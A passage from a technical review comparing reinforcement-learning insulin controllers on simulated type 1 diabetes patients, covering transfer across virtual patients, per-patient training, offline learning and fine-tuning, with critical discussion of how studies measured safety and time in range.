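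The agent has more information about meals than a closed-loop controller would. Its 14 inputs include the time and size of the next scheduled meal and the amount of carbohydrate still in the gut. It has less information about the patient's past, because the inputs describe the present moment and add only a few summaries, such as the time since the last bolus and how much of that insulin is still active. The policy is a small network without memory, so it has no record of how far glucose fell after earlier doses. A policy with such a record might lose less control on unseen patients, but the benchmark does not include one.

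Kwon and colleagues do not state which conditions the table pools, but it presumably mixes type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because they trained policies for all three conditions. Their appendix reports results on unseen patients separately for each condition. For CPO, these average 80.0%, compared with 76.7% in the table. The appendix averages are higher for all eight algorithms, by 0.2 to 3.7 points, so the two sets of figures must come from different runs or different weights. If the appendix averages replaced the table's figures for unseen patients, and the figures for training patients needed no similar correction, the mean loss of the seven competent algorithms would be about 8 points instead of 10.4.

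The length of the test probably does not explain the loss. Training episodes lasted one day and test episodes seven, so small errors had more time to accumulate in testing. However, the appendix describes the results on training patients as seven-day results too. If that also applies to the main table, as seems likely, both of its columns include the effect of the longer run.

The appendix reports type 1 diabetes separately only for unseen patients, so the paper doesn't provide enough data to calculate the type 1 gap between training and unseen patients. The seven competent algorithms kept the unseen type 1 patients in range between 74.4% (CUP) and 81.7% (CPO) of the time. CUP had the lowest time in range of the seven for these patients, although it had the highest in the pooled table. Readings below 70 mg/dL were more common (7.8 to 13.4%) than readings above 180 (0.3 to 5.4%). It is unclear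 whether the change of patient caused the low readings, because the policies may have produced them in the training patients too.

The largest uncertainty is that this is the raw gap. Kwon and colleagues did not train policies on patients #002 to #010, so there is no J_j(π_j) to compare with. If the three training patients are easy to control, part of the ten points is a difference in difficulty. Some evidence suggests they are not easy, since Fox and colleagues found seven simglucose patients reliably challenging, including child#001 and adult#001. If the same holds in GlucoSim, the unseen patients are on average easier than the training patients, and the raw gap understates the transfer loss. The alterations to the patients' parameters make this uncertain, and only training on the other patients would settle it.

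Kwon and colleagues argue that training on a single patient forces the agent to learn dynamics that generalize. This seems backwards, because training on one patient does not reward a policy for working on others. Their better reason for the design is that a real developer may have little data from any one patient. The benchmark measures how a policy performs under those conditions, before any remedy such as the safety filter they add later.

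### A borrowed policy against a tuned controller

Fox and colleagues come closer to measuring the transfer loss, because they trained a policy on each of the thirty simglucose patients and also tested policies on patients they were not trained on. For each age group, they took one patient's fully trained policy and applied it to the group. The source patients were probably child#001, adolescent#004 and adult#001, whom they had also used to tune the method. They intended the transferred policy as a starting point for fine-tuning, but they report its performance before fine-tuning.

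| Controller | Preparation for the test patient | Median risk over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-specific policy | About 16.5 simulated years of training | 6.50 |
| PID control | Repeated search for the best settings | 8.86 |
| Borrowed policy | The patient's basal rate only | 10.31 |

The median risk was 3.8 points (59%) higher under the borrowed policy than under the patient-specific policies. This is a rough measure of transfer loss because the difference between two medians over all patients can differ from the typical loss of an individual patient.

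The borrowed policy was weaker than PID control but still did surprisingly well. Its risk was lower than the median PID risk in over 40% of the ten-day test runs, and a controller exactly as good as PID control would achieve this in about half. The PID controller also used settings chosen to minimize each patient's risk, while the borrowed policy had never trained on data from that patient (unless the patient was its source).

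None of the runs with the borrowed policy ended in what Fox and colleagues call a catastrophic failure, a glucose level below 5 mg/dL. PID control had such failures in 0.12% of runs, and the patient-specific policies in 0.07%. This is only partly reassuring, because glucose can stay dangerously low for a long time without falling below 5. Fox and colleagues do not report how much time the borrowed policy left patients below 70 or above 180. A higher risk with no failures would fit a cautious policy that leaves glucose high, but other explanations are possible.

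The results may also include the three source patients, for whom the policy was not borrowed. They would make up only a tenth of the runs, which limits the possible error. If all of their runs had a risk below 10.31, that value would be the 44th percentile of the remaining runs rather than the median. If the policy beat the PID median in every run on its source patients, it might have done so in only a third of the runs on unseen patients.

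The two studies' results are more similar than a ten-point loss in one and a near-tie with PID control in the other suggest. In both, a policy moved to another patient of the same age group performed clearly worse but still provided some control. Absolute TIR levels are of little use for comparing results across simulators. The seven competent policies in Kwon and colleagues' benchmark averaged 75.4% TIR on unseen patients, while Fox and colleagues' policies achieved 72.7% on their own patients. The benchmark's policies most likely scored higher because they knew when the next meal was due.

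### What the borrowed policy already knows

When Fox and colleagues tested a policy on a new patient, they still scaled its doses by that patient's basal rate. A policy moved from child#001 to child#005 therefore gives larger doses without any training on child#005.

Kwon and colleagues also scale the doses by a maximum bolus specific to each patient. Neither study tested unseen patients without such scaling, and removing it would very likely have increased the loss of control.

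Scaling doses by the basal rate can also go wrong, as it did for subject 9 in Dei Rossi's thesis. The learning program could only give doses that were multiples of the subject's basal rate, and subject 9's rate was 30 to 50% higher than usual, so the strongest doses were unusually large. For more than 3,000 simulated days of training, the program kept this subject in deep hypoglycemia most of the time. It then learned a policy that left glucose high 61% of the time and still caused frequent severe lows. When Dei Rossi capped doses at six times the basal rate, the same method reached 70.4% TIR with almost no time below 70.

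These policies were trained from scratch with settings that Dei Rossi had tuned on subject 1 and then kept fixed, so the experiment tests whether one training recipe works across patients, not how well a policy transfers. The recipe gave satisfactory policies for eight of the ten adults. Subject 6 reached only 56.2%, which may be close to the best that this patient allows. Subject 9's problem came from assuming that a patient with a high basal rate can also tolerate proportionally high doses at other times. A policy transferred from another patient would rely on the same assumption, with no further training to correct it.

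Atanasious, Becchetti and colleagues (2024) make a more optimistic claim in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type-1 Diabetes with Cross-Patient Generalization*. They trained a controller in simglucose with deep deterministic policy gradient, in which the policy outputs a single dose for each situation and a critic indicates whether a slightly larger or smaller dose would have been better. They report that the controller kept glucose normal across a group of virtual adults and outperformed clinical practice, without data on how much carbohydrate the patients had eaten. They describe the test as "inter-cluster", which suggests they grouped the adults by similarity and tested across the groups.

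If so, this was a harder test than one on similar patients. But the abstract gives no figures for the result, and outperforming clinical practice doesn't show that the controller transferred without loss. A controller could beat standard dosing in every adult and still do much worse than a policy trained on that adult. The result is compatible with that of Fox and colleagues, whose borrowed policy came close to a conventional controller but did much worse than patient-specific training.

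None of these studies reports a test of an adult's policy on a child. Kwon and colleagues and Fox and colleagues stayed within age groups, and the other two studies used adults. The loss of control can therefore only be guessed from the patients' parameters. Adult#001 needs 2.9 times as much insulin per day as child#001, only slightly more than the 2.6-fold difference between the children with the highest and lowest needs. If doses are scaled well, moving a policy from an adult to a child might therefore lose little more control than some moves between children. Without scaling, the move would be dangerous because the child would get too much insulin. By the rule for the correction factor, a dose that lowers adult#001's glucose by 50 mg/dL would lower child#001's by 144 mg/dL.

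### Designing a test over patients

A result on "new" data in this field can mean new meals or new patients. In their main experiment, Fox and colleagues used different random seeds for training, validation and testing. The seeds determined the meal schedule and the sensor noise, while the patient stayed the same. This tests whether a policy can handle unfamiliar meals, but not whether it works on other patients. Testing that requires keeping whole patients out of training.

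Test patients also stop being unseen when researchers use them to make choices about training, such as which learning rate to use or which saved version of a policy to keep, even if the policy never trained on them. A proper design therefore needs three sets of patients, and ten per cohort are very few to split three ways. Suppose a researcher trains on six children, makes choices on two and tests on the last two. In 62% of random draws, the test pair would include neither child#005 nor child#007, and the researcher would learn nothing about the two children whose insulin needs differ most from the rest.

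Testing on all nine remaining patients helps, but their average is still an imprecise estimate for a larger population. Across Dei Rossi's ten adults, using the milder doses for subject 9, TIR had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. With a similar spread, the average over nine patients has a 95% margin of about ±4.6 points. The margins Kwon and colleagues report describe variation between training seeds, not between patients. Testing on more patients also cannot show how much the results depend on the choice of training patient. Child#001, for example, needs less insulin than seven of the other nine children.

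Training on every patient in turn and testing each policy on all the others would separate these effects. For one cohort, this gives a ten-by-ten table. Its diagonal holds the results of the patient-specific policies, and every other entry gives a raw gap and a transfer loss. With three seeds and all three age groups, this would take 90 training runs for one algorithm and type 1 diabetes alone. Kwon and colleagues' benchmark took 216, so the experiment is feasible for someone willing to study fewer algorithms.

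The tests also need to be long. Fox and colleagues tested their fine-tuned policies over 9,000 ten-day runs and found 20 catastrophic failures. None occurred in the first five test seeds, which covered more than twelve simulated years. Three-day runs produced only five failures.

A median over patients can hide one whose glucose the policy controls very badly. Among Dei Rossi's ten adults, raising subject 9's time in range from 37.2% to 70.4% raises the median only from 68.4% to 69.4%. Each patient has even less influence on a median over all the runs of thirty patients.

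Averages of a single outcome can mislead similarly. With the original doses, subject 9 spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, slightly less than subject 6 at 2.0%. But subject 9's low blood glucose index, which weights low readings by how dangerous they are, was 113.4, compared with 0.7 for subject 6. For subject 3, one bad day in a thousand test days raised the average index from 0.2 to 3.2. Dei Rossi lists 0.2 in the results and describes the bad day in the text.

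## Training a separate controller for each patient

Transfer loss compares a borrowed policy with the patient's own, so it depends on how good the patient's own policy is. Training a good one has usually taken years of simulated treatment, much of it under policies that would be unsafe for a real person. Researchers have tried to fit a controller to one patient with less data, or with data from safer treatment.

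### Training from scratch on each patient

Fox and colleagues call their patient-specific method RL-Scratch because each patient's policy starts from random network weights. The policy and its critics are recurrent networks. Two layers of gated recurrent units process the four-hour history in order, and each layer carries a summary of 128 numbers from one time step to the next. This helps the network recognize patterns such as glucose rising despite recent insulin, which usually means an unannounced meal.

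Each patient had their own network weights and dose ceiling, but the network design, learning rate and reward were the same for all thirty. After the 300 training rounds, the researchers tested each patient's policies on 100 ten-day runs for each of three training seeds, or 3,000 days per patient.

| Median over all test runs | Risk | TIR | Below 70 | Above 180 | Runs with a catastrophic failure |
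|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| RL-Scratch | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |

The last column is a rate, not a median. RL-Scratch reduced median risk by 27% but raised TIR by only one percentage point. Most of the benefit came from reducing low glucose, which the risk score penalizes heavily, and time above 180 rose slightly. The improvement was consistent across patients. Fox and colleagues ranked PID control, RL-Scratch and a fine-tuned version of RL-Scratch by median risk for each patient, and PID's average rank of 2.97 means it came last for 29 of the 30 patients.

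The difference in failures is much less certain. Out of 9,000 runs, the rates correspond to about eleven failures for PID and six for RL-Scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract's more impressive result, a fall in median risk from 8.34 to 4.24, compares idealized manual dosing with a version of the learned controller that received automatic meal boluses.

The PID settings were also chosen for each patient, so the comparison tests a flexible individual controller against a simple one and doesn't measure the value of individual training. The network did better partly because it responded faster, with insulin delivery peaking about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with roughly 60 minutes for PID.

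A patient-specific policy can also fit the patient's routine. For adult#001, Fox and colleagues fixed the meal sizes, removed snacks, and varied how regular the mealtimes were. Reducing the standard deviation of mealtimes from ten hours to 0.1 lowered mean risk by 12% under PID and by 24% under RL-Scratch. Some of this is because meals no longer came close together, but the larger drop under RL-Scratch suggests that the network learned the schedule. Such a policy might need retraining when the patient changes jobs, even if their physiology stays the same.

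### Choosing which version to keep

The policy sometimes became much worse from one training round to the next, so the results depend heavily on which version the researchers kept. After every round, they ran the current policy for ten validation days. They then compared three ways of choosing a version.

| Version kept | Test runs with a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| The last one | Almost half |
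| The one with the lowest validation risk | Nearly a fifth |
| The one with the lowest risk among those that kept validation glucose at 30 mg/dL or above | 0.07% |

The lowest average risk was probably such a poor guide partly because an average can hide a short, severe low. A reading of 30 mg/dL has a risk of about 129, but an hour at that level adds only about 0.5 to the average over ten days. Slightly better control during the rest of the run could offset that. The minimum of 30 mg/dL excludes such a policy regardless of its average.

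The 0.07% therefore reflects both training and selection. Emerson and colleagues tested a similar recurrent soft actor-critic but used the final weights, and 13.3% of their runs ended with glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Average TIR was 34.9%. They argue that final weights are more realistic because a device that keeps adapting to its user would run its latest policy. They attribute most of the difference between their results and those of Fox and colleagues to the use of final weights.

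The amount of training may matter just as much. Emerson and colleagues report training every algorithm on 208 days of data. If that includes this one, it had far too little data, because RL-Scratch still failed in more than 17% of runs at every point before round 50 (1,000 days into training).

Three other measures made RL-Scratch safer. The first was the penalty for ending a run at an extreme glucose level, which cut failures from 4.2% to 0.2% on six patients. The second was changing the random seed at every reset, so that the policy trained on new meals and sensor noise. This cut failures from 2.05% to 0.15% on seven patients who were hard to control. Adult#009 accounted for much of that reduction, so the size of the benefit for a typical patient is unclear.

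Fox and colleagues also tried keeping the best of the three training seeds for each patient, again chosen on validation data. This removed the remaining failures, but it left only 3,000 test runs, and zero failures in 3,000 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.1%. Choosing among three seeds also requires three times as much training as using one.

The usual figure of 16.5 years excludes validation, even for one seed. Validating for ten days after each of 300 rounds adds 3,000 days, or more than eight years. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a real patient would have to live through those days under policies nobody had yet checked.

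### Learning from recorded doses

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record of past dosing decisions and never tries a dose itself. In 2023, Emerson and colleagues used this method to train a separate policy for each of the thirty simglucose patients. Each policy learned from 208 days of that patient's data, in which a PID controller tuned to the patient had set the basal insulin. The researchers kept the published default algorithm settings for every patient, because tuning them would have meant trying out policies on the patient.

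A critic may overestimate the value of a dose that the record doesn't contain, such as an unusually large one, and with no new experience to correct the error, the policy learns to give it. The three algorithms in the study address this differently. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the policy to doses similar to the recorded ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar doses. TD3-BC penalizes the policy during training for departing from the recorded controller's doses.

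TD3-BC had the best overall results:

| | TIR, PID | TIR, TD3-BC | Below 70, PID | Below 70, TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65.8% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adolescents | 60.6% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Children | 54.2% | 60.1% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| All thirty | 61.6% | 65.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The age groups do not average exactly to the overall figures, but both give almost the same gain. BCQ reached a slightly higher TIR (65.8%) with more low glucose (1.0%), while CQL was so conservative that its TIR fell to 56.2%.

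This task was easier than Fox and colleagues' fully closed loop because the learned policy controlled only the basal insulin, while a standard calculator set meal boluses from announced carbohydrates. The policy also received an estimate of the carbohydrate still active, which the PID controller did not. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement.

TD3-BC needed about 100 days of data to outperform PID control, and did poorly with about 20. Collecting 100 days of data from a real person is feasible. When the data came from the twentieth-best PID settings instead of the best, TD3-BC's TIR fell by 13.2 points and its time below 70 rose by 8.1 points. It still improved on the controller it had learned from, but a badly treated patient would get a much worse policy than a well-treated one. Gaps in the sensor data also reduced TIR by up to 7.3 points, probably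 because the researchers filled them with the target glucose level, which the policy could not distinguish from a real reading.

Offline learning also doesn't remove every risk to the patient. Emerson and colleagues added random variation to the basal doses so that the record would contain more than one response to each situation. A clinic would have to decide how much of this variation is acceptable, or do without it. None of the 270 test runs for each of the three offline algorithms ended in failure, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, well above the rates Fox and colleagues measured.

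*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) also tailors the reward to each patient. Its controller learns a patient's preferences from labelled examples, then uses them to score that patient's recorded data for offline training. The tests used simulated feedback and three virtual patients, the one of median weight from each cohort, so they provide little evidence about patients at the extremes.

### Individual settings from four days of data

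Some of a controller's settings may not need to be fitted to each patient. Daskalaki and colleagues, whose controller changes the basal rate and carbohydrate ratio once a day, concluded that the discount factor, the critic's learning rate and the relative penalties for high and low glucose could be the same for everyone. The starting basal rate, the starting carbohydrate ratio and the starting values of the policy had to be set individually.

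That policy uses only two numbers, the day's average excursion above 180 and below 70 mg/dL, and multiplies each by a weight to get a percentage change in insulin for the next day. A fixed safety rule provides half of the final change. Daskalaki and colleagues set the starting weights by dividing two constants by the patient's transfer entropy, estimated from four days of ordinary treatment. A patient whose insulin record strongly predicts later glucose has high transfer entropy and therefore starts with smaller daily changes.

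They compared this individual start with starting weights of zero for everyone. These are the results with varying insulin sensitivity:

| | Below 70, zero start | Below 70, individual start | Above 180, zero start | Above 180, individual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Adolescents | 1.0% | 1.4% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Children | 3.1% | 1.4% | 16.4% | 21.2% |

The individual start reduced low glucose in the children but increased high glucose. For adolescents, it was slightly worse on both measures. Most of the reduction in low glucose compared with fixed doses came from the daily learning, since even the zero start cut the children's time below 70 from 19.5% to 3.1%. Both versions also began from a basal rate and carbohydrate ratio that the simulator had already optimized for each patient. These settings, which require no reinforcement learning, may be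 the most valuable individual information in the system.

### Individual dose limits and other recent controllers

*Deep reinforcement learning for Type 1 Diabetes* (Marchetti, Sasso and colleagues, 2025) introduces Dual PPO, a controller with individual limits on insulin. It has two policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how much each update can change a policy. One policy can give larger doses and acts when glucose is above a threshold, while the other has a lower cap and acts below that threshold. If glucose falls under a second, lower threshold, the controller gives no insulin. The researchers chose the caps and thresholds for each patient by testing combinations of pre-trained policies.

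On ten virtual adults, Dual PPO achieved 69.3% TIR, against 61.7% for a single PPO policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Edge Computing for Type-1 Diabetes Management* (Marchetti, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the same system, lists individually optimized settings for the single policy as well. The 7.6-point gain therefore seems to come from having two policies with different caps rather than from personalization, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse a shared cap would be.

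In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) report much better control. They trained a PPO policy for each of the thirty simglucose patients, without meal announcements, and reached a median TIR of 87.5%. The lowest value for any patient was 76.7%. No run ended in failure, and the policies almost eliminated time below 50 and above 300 mg/dL.

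They present this as an improvement of almost 15 points over Fox and colleagues' 72.7%, but they took that figure from the earlier paper and did not rerun the controller under their own conditions. Their patients ate at more regular times, within half an hour of a fixed schedule, although the adults' meals were large. They also compare their median risk of 5.8 with Fox and colleagues' 6.5, but the two figures come from different risk formulas. They tested each patient's controller for only ten days, which is far too few to detect rare failures, while Fox and colleagues tested for 3,000.

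Some of the improvement may also come from the safety module that Zhao and colleagues apply to every dose, which is the same for all patients. It multiplies the dose by the ratio of current glucose to an ideal level of 112.5 mg/dL, and again by the square of the ratio of the current reading to the previous one. If glucose has risen from 190 to 200 mg/dL, the module almost doubles the dose. Below 80 mg/dL, it stops insulin. The paper does not report results without the module, so the contribution of the individually trained networks is unknown.

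Adolescent#001 had the best result, at 99.1% TIR, and was also the patient used to select the improvements to PPO. This could be a coincidence, but a training method chosen on one patient may suit that patient best even when each patient has a separate network.

Researchers still train separate controllers for each patient. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026), which aims to change the insulin rate less often, uses a separate PPO policy for each of the ten simglucose adults, trained for 2,000 episodes per patient. The maximum insulin rate is 0.15 units a minute for all ten.

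### What an individual controller costs

The main approaches differ greatly in how much they take from the patient and in what they fit to them.

| Study | Data for each patient | Individual | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 16.5 years of trial and error, plus validation | Network weights, dose ceiling, version kept | Network design, training settings, reward |
| Zhao and colleagues | More than 4,000 days of trial and error | Network weights | Training settings, reward, safety module |
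| Emerson and colleagues | 208 days of recorded treatment | Network weights, PID settings behind the data, meal bolus settings | Algorithm settings, reward |
| Daskalaki and colleagues | Four days of recorded treatment, then daily learning | Starting doses and starting policy | Learning settings, cost weights, safety rule |
| Marchetti and colleagues | Search on a simulated copy of the patient | Insulin caps and glucose thresholds | Two-policy design |

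Full individual training gives the network the best chance to fit the patient's physiology. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, it led to clearly lower risk than either a borrowed policy or a well-tuned PID controller. If simulated time were the only drawback, it would be the obvious choice for most patients, though not for adolescent#002, whose policies learned to give no insulin.

For a real person, the danger during training is a bigger obstacle than its length. The patient receives doses from every intermediate policy, including those the researchers later reject. Before round 50, more than 17% of ten-day test runs with RL-Scratch ended in catastrophic failure. If that risk were the same for every patient and every run, a patient would have about a 16% chance of getting through 100 days without a catastrophic failure. The danger would be lower for real people because they would eat when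 their glucose fell, but no clinic could accept a risk close to the simulated one. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which needs more than a decade of treatment per patient and fails frequently during that time.

Emerson and colleagues' results are more relevant to a clinic, even though the gain was only 3.7 points of TIR. They show that a few months of data from an adequate controller can be enough to train a better one. But the patient must already have an adequate controller, and the new policy can learn little about doses that controller never gave.

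Training on a simulated copy of the patient, as in Marchetti's procedure, would avoid the danger of training on the real one. But someone would have to estimate the copy's parameters from that person's glucose and insulin records. Errors in those estimates would matter in the same way as differences between patients, because a policy trained on an inaccurate copy is effectively trained on someone similar. Per-patient experiments in simglucose avoid this problem because they use exactly the same patient parameters in training and testing.

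## Training on several patients, then fine-tuning on one

Developers can spare a new patient most of the trial and error by first training the controller on other virtual patients. They can then use it unchanged, as a population policy, or fine-tune it by continuing the training on the new patient's data.

### What pooling asks of a policy

Training on one patient searches for the policy with the highest J(π, θ₁). If the simulator instead picks one of n patients at random for each run, training searches for the policy with the highest average:

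(1/n)·[J(π, θ₁) + J(π, θ₂) + … + J(π, θₙ)]

A policy can score well on this average in two ways. It can give doses that every patient tolerates, which in practice means doses small enough for the most sensitive patients. Or it can use recent readings to estimate how strongly the current patient responds to insulin, and adjust its doses accordingly.

Estimating a patient's response to insulin improves control, but the data is hard to collect safely. For example, two hypothetical patients might need 20 and 40 units a day and have correction factors of 90 and 45 mg/dL per unit. By the linear rule, a dose of 0.1 units lowers glucose by 9 mg/dL in the first and 4.5 in the second, and sensor noise can easily hide that difference. A full unit increases the difference to 45 mg/dL, but it would take the more sensitive patient from 150 to 60. The same dose would be informative and safe at 250, but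 glucose that high usually follows a meal, when unannounced food makes the effect of insulin hardest to measure.

An average can also hide a bad result for one patient. If a change in the policy raises TIR by two points in nine patients and lowers it by 15 in the tenth, the average still rises by 0.3 points. Training on glycemic risk gives some protection when the tenth patient's problem is low glucose, because the risk measure penalizes severe lows heavily, but much less when the patient's glucose stays moderately high.

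Pooling patients makes training more likely to include unusual ones. A randomly chosen child has a 20% chance of being child#005 or child#007, the two with by far the highest insulin needs. Six randomly chosen children have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

### One reading as the only input

In *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa trained controllers for three groups of simglucose patients, using soft actor-critic and PPO. The controllers' only input is the latest CGM reading. They decide every 30 to 60 minutes instead of every five, because a reading taken right after a dose reflects almost none of its effect.

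The researchers report longer periods of safe glucose and lower risk than with standard baselines, including PID control, or similar recent controllers. This is surprising because the policy's only input is a single glucose reading, which isn't enough to estimate a patient's sensitivity to insulin. Any policy shared by a group therefore has to rely on doses that suit the group as a whole. The one-hour interval between actions probably helps by leaving less opportunity for insulin stacking, but it can also delay the response to a meal by most of an hour.

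### The Durham controller

Milton and Lieck (2025), in *Fully-Automated Patient-Agnostic Diabetes Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divided the virtual cohort into training, validation and test patients. They used soft actor-critic to train one population policy and tested it on unseen patients, without meal announcements or adjustments for individual patients. If the dose ceiling was also the same for every patient, this task was harder than the transfer task in Fox and colleagues' study, where policies trained on other patients received each new patient's basal rate.

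| Controller | Fitted to the test patient? | TIR |
|---|---|---|
| Milton and Lieck's population policy | No | 80.3% |
| PID control | Yes | 77.3% |
| Fox and colleagues' approach | Yes | 72.7% |

The comparison with PID is more useful because it shows that a policy never trained on the test patients did three points better than a simple controller tuned to each of them.

The 7.6-point lead over Fox and colleagues is less convincing. Milton and Lieck probably quoted the 72.7% they report for Fox and colleagues instead of running the method again, since it is identical to the median in Fox and colleagues' paper. Milton and Lieck also amended simglucose and added standardized meal scenarios, which may have made the task easier. PID control reached 77.3% in their tests but only 71.7% in Fox and colleagues'. Measured against PID in the same study, the population policy gained 3.0 points and Fox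 and colleagues' patient-specific policies gained 1.0, which reduces the population policy's lead to 2.0 points.

*RLAP*, Milton's published code for the study, includes an option to choose between versions of a policy by running each for three days on every validation patient. It saves a version whenever the average risk reaches a new low. This favors policies that work across patients, which the training score alone does not. However, the lowest average risk alone was a poor guide to safety in Fox and colleagues' experiments, and a rare failure may not appear in three days.

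*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses a three-way split, with 18 patients for training, six for validation and six for testing, and equal numbers from each age group. If TIR varies as much among the six test patients as among Dei Rossi's ten adults, their average TIR has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 percentage points. A comparison with PID in the same patients can be more precise, because it removes much of the variation that arises because some patients' glucose is harder to control.

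### Thirty days of personal training

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network's weights on one patient's data. The main danger with little data is overfitting, where the network adapts to chance events in a few weeks of data and loses what it had learned about glucose control in general.

*Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) trained a general model for 1,500 simulated days, fine-tuned it on each patient for 30 days, and tested it for 90 days. The patients were ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents from a later version of the UVA/Padova simulator than the one simglucose is based on.

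The controller adjusts only the basal insulin. Every five minutes it sets the rate to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the patient's known basal rate, while a standard calculator sets the meal boluses from announced carbohydrates. A second version can also give small doses of glucagon. The network receives the last hour of glucose readings, meals and hormone doses, and estimates the future reward of each option.

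In general training, the program starts by choosing half its actions at random and gradually reduces this to 1%. It learns with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best next action and a second, older copy estimates its value. For an action a that earns reward r and leads to observation o′, the training target is:

r + γ·Q₂(o′, the action with the highest Q₁ at o′)

Using two networks reduces the tendency to overrate an action whose estimate happens to be too high.

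To fine-tune, the program copies the general weights and fills the new patient's memory with records from general training. It chooses doses with the current network, and a safety rule stops basal insulin whenever glucose is below 80 mg/dL. Each new step from the patient overwrites an old record. The memory holds 5,000 steps, so after a little over 17 days all the records come from the new patient. Training draws more often on steps that the network predicted badly, and a small penalty on large weights limits overfitting. The program can also freeze the early layers, which Zhu and colleagues found to contain behavior useful for all patients, such as stopping insulin when glucose is heading towards a low.

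They compared the result with standard treatment using the same kind of bolus calculator and a pump that suspends insulin at low glucose.

| Cohort and treatment | TIR | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, standard | 77.6% | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| Adults, learned insulin control | 80.9% | 2.1% | 17.0% |
| Adults, learned insulin and glucagon | 85.6% | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| Adolescents, standard | 55.5% | 6.9% | 37.6% |
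| Adolescents, learned insulin control | 65.9% | 5.5% | 28.6% |
| Adolescents, learned insulin and glucagon | 78.8% | 2.6% | 18.5% |

The adolescents gained ten points of TIR with insulin alone, three times as much as the adults. They still differed widely from one another, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, compared with 14.7 under standard treatment. Adding glucagon cut the standard deviation to 6.6. Much of the improvement in the hardest-to-treat patients therefore seems to have come from glucagon, which simglucose cannot simulate.

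These figures don't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, because Zhu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned controllers with standard treatment, not with the general model before fine-tuning. A learning curve for the version with glucagon rises during the thirty days, but they describe its initial performance as already good, so some of the gain over standard treatment was present before any personal training.

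It is also unclear how far the general model was a population policy. Zhu and colleagues describe training it on the average subject of each cohort, but their account of the experiment adds the ten adults and ten adolescents. If they used only the average subjects, the model was not trained on the differences between patients, and if they used the others too, it had already been trained on the test patients.

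Zhu and colleagues also chose the reward using one simulated patient. They tested four versions by training on the adult subject with glucagon, got TIR scores of 75, 88, 86 and 93%, and used the best version for every subject. They set the discount factor to 0.9, so a low two hours after a dose has 8% of its full weight in the network's estimate of the dose's value, compared with 79% at Fox and colleagues' 0.99. This is less dangerous than it would be in a controller that gives its own meal boluses, but much of the protection against late lows must come from the 80 mg/dL rule.

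### Fine-tuning can add danger

Fox and colleagues' fine-tuning method, RL-Trans, starts from the fully trained policy and critics of one patient, not several, in the new patient's age group. It then trains them on the new patient for up to 50 rounds of 20 days, with ten validation days after each round.

| Training on the new patient | Median risk | Runs with a catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|
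| None | 10.31 | 0% |
| 5 rounds (100 days) | – | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds (200 days) | 7.95 | – |
| 50 rounds (1,000 days) | 6.83 | 0.22% |
| RL-Scratch, 300 rounds (6,000 days) | 6.50 | 0.07% |

After ten rounds, the fine-tuned policies had a lower risk than the median PID run in 59.6% of test runs, up from just over 40% without fine-tuning. If the difference between the risks of 10.31 and 6.50 is attributed to using a policy not trained specifically for the patient, 200 days of fine-tuning removed 62% of that difference and 1,000 days removed 91%.

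This is much less than 16.5 years, but Fox and colleagues consider two years or more of individual data infeasible for most health applications. The final policies had almost the same TIR as PID control (71.9% against 71.7%) but less low glucose, with a median of 1.0% of time below 70 mg/dL instead of 2.0%.

Fox and colleagues write that transfer can surpass training from scratch, which is true of some patients but not of the median. Their average ranks imply that RL-Trans had a lower median risk than RL-Scratch in nine or ten of the thirty patients.

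The failure rates are more worrying. The transferred policies had no catastrophic failures before fine-tuning, but after 100 days of fine-tuning, about one run in 200 took glucose below 5 mg/dL. At that rate, a patient would have roughly a 5% chance of such a failure over 100 days. Further training reduced the rate to 0.22%, and keeping only the best of three training seeds lowered it to 0.13%.

Fox and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may produce overly aggressive dosing. The policy trained on several patients presumably left many patients with somewhat high glucose, so the easiest way to reduce risk was to give more insulin. This helps most patients, but a policy that has just learned to give more insulin has had little training on how much is safe.

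A change in the reward may also have contributed. For fine-tuning, they removed the penalty of 100,000 for ending a run at an extreme glucose level and added 100 to the reward at every step. They found that this made training more consistent, and considered the penalty unnecessary for policies that were already stable. By the correct risk formula, every reading between about 36 and 573 mg/dL then earns a positive reward, so a policy loses future reward if the run ends. But at a typical risk of 6.5, that loss is only about 9,350 after discounting, less than a tenth of the old penalty. The copied critics also start with estimates suited to the old reward, which are roughly 10,000 too low for the new one, so policy updates based on them may be unreliable until training corrects them.

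The 0.5% probably understates the danger to a patient during those 100 days, because Fox and colleagues measured it only on the versions they kept, and they tested those without random exploration.

### Starting from a similar patient

In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Basu, Kondrup and colleagues choose the source patient by similarity. They argue against using a cohort average, because outliers distort it and it suits patients with average physiology best. Outliers do distort the average TDI of the ten simglucose children. It is 22.8 units, which is more than eight of them need and far less than the other two need.

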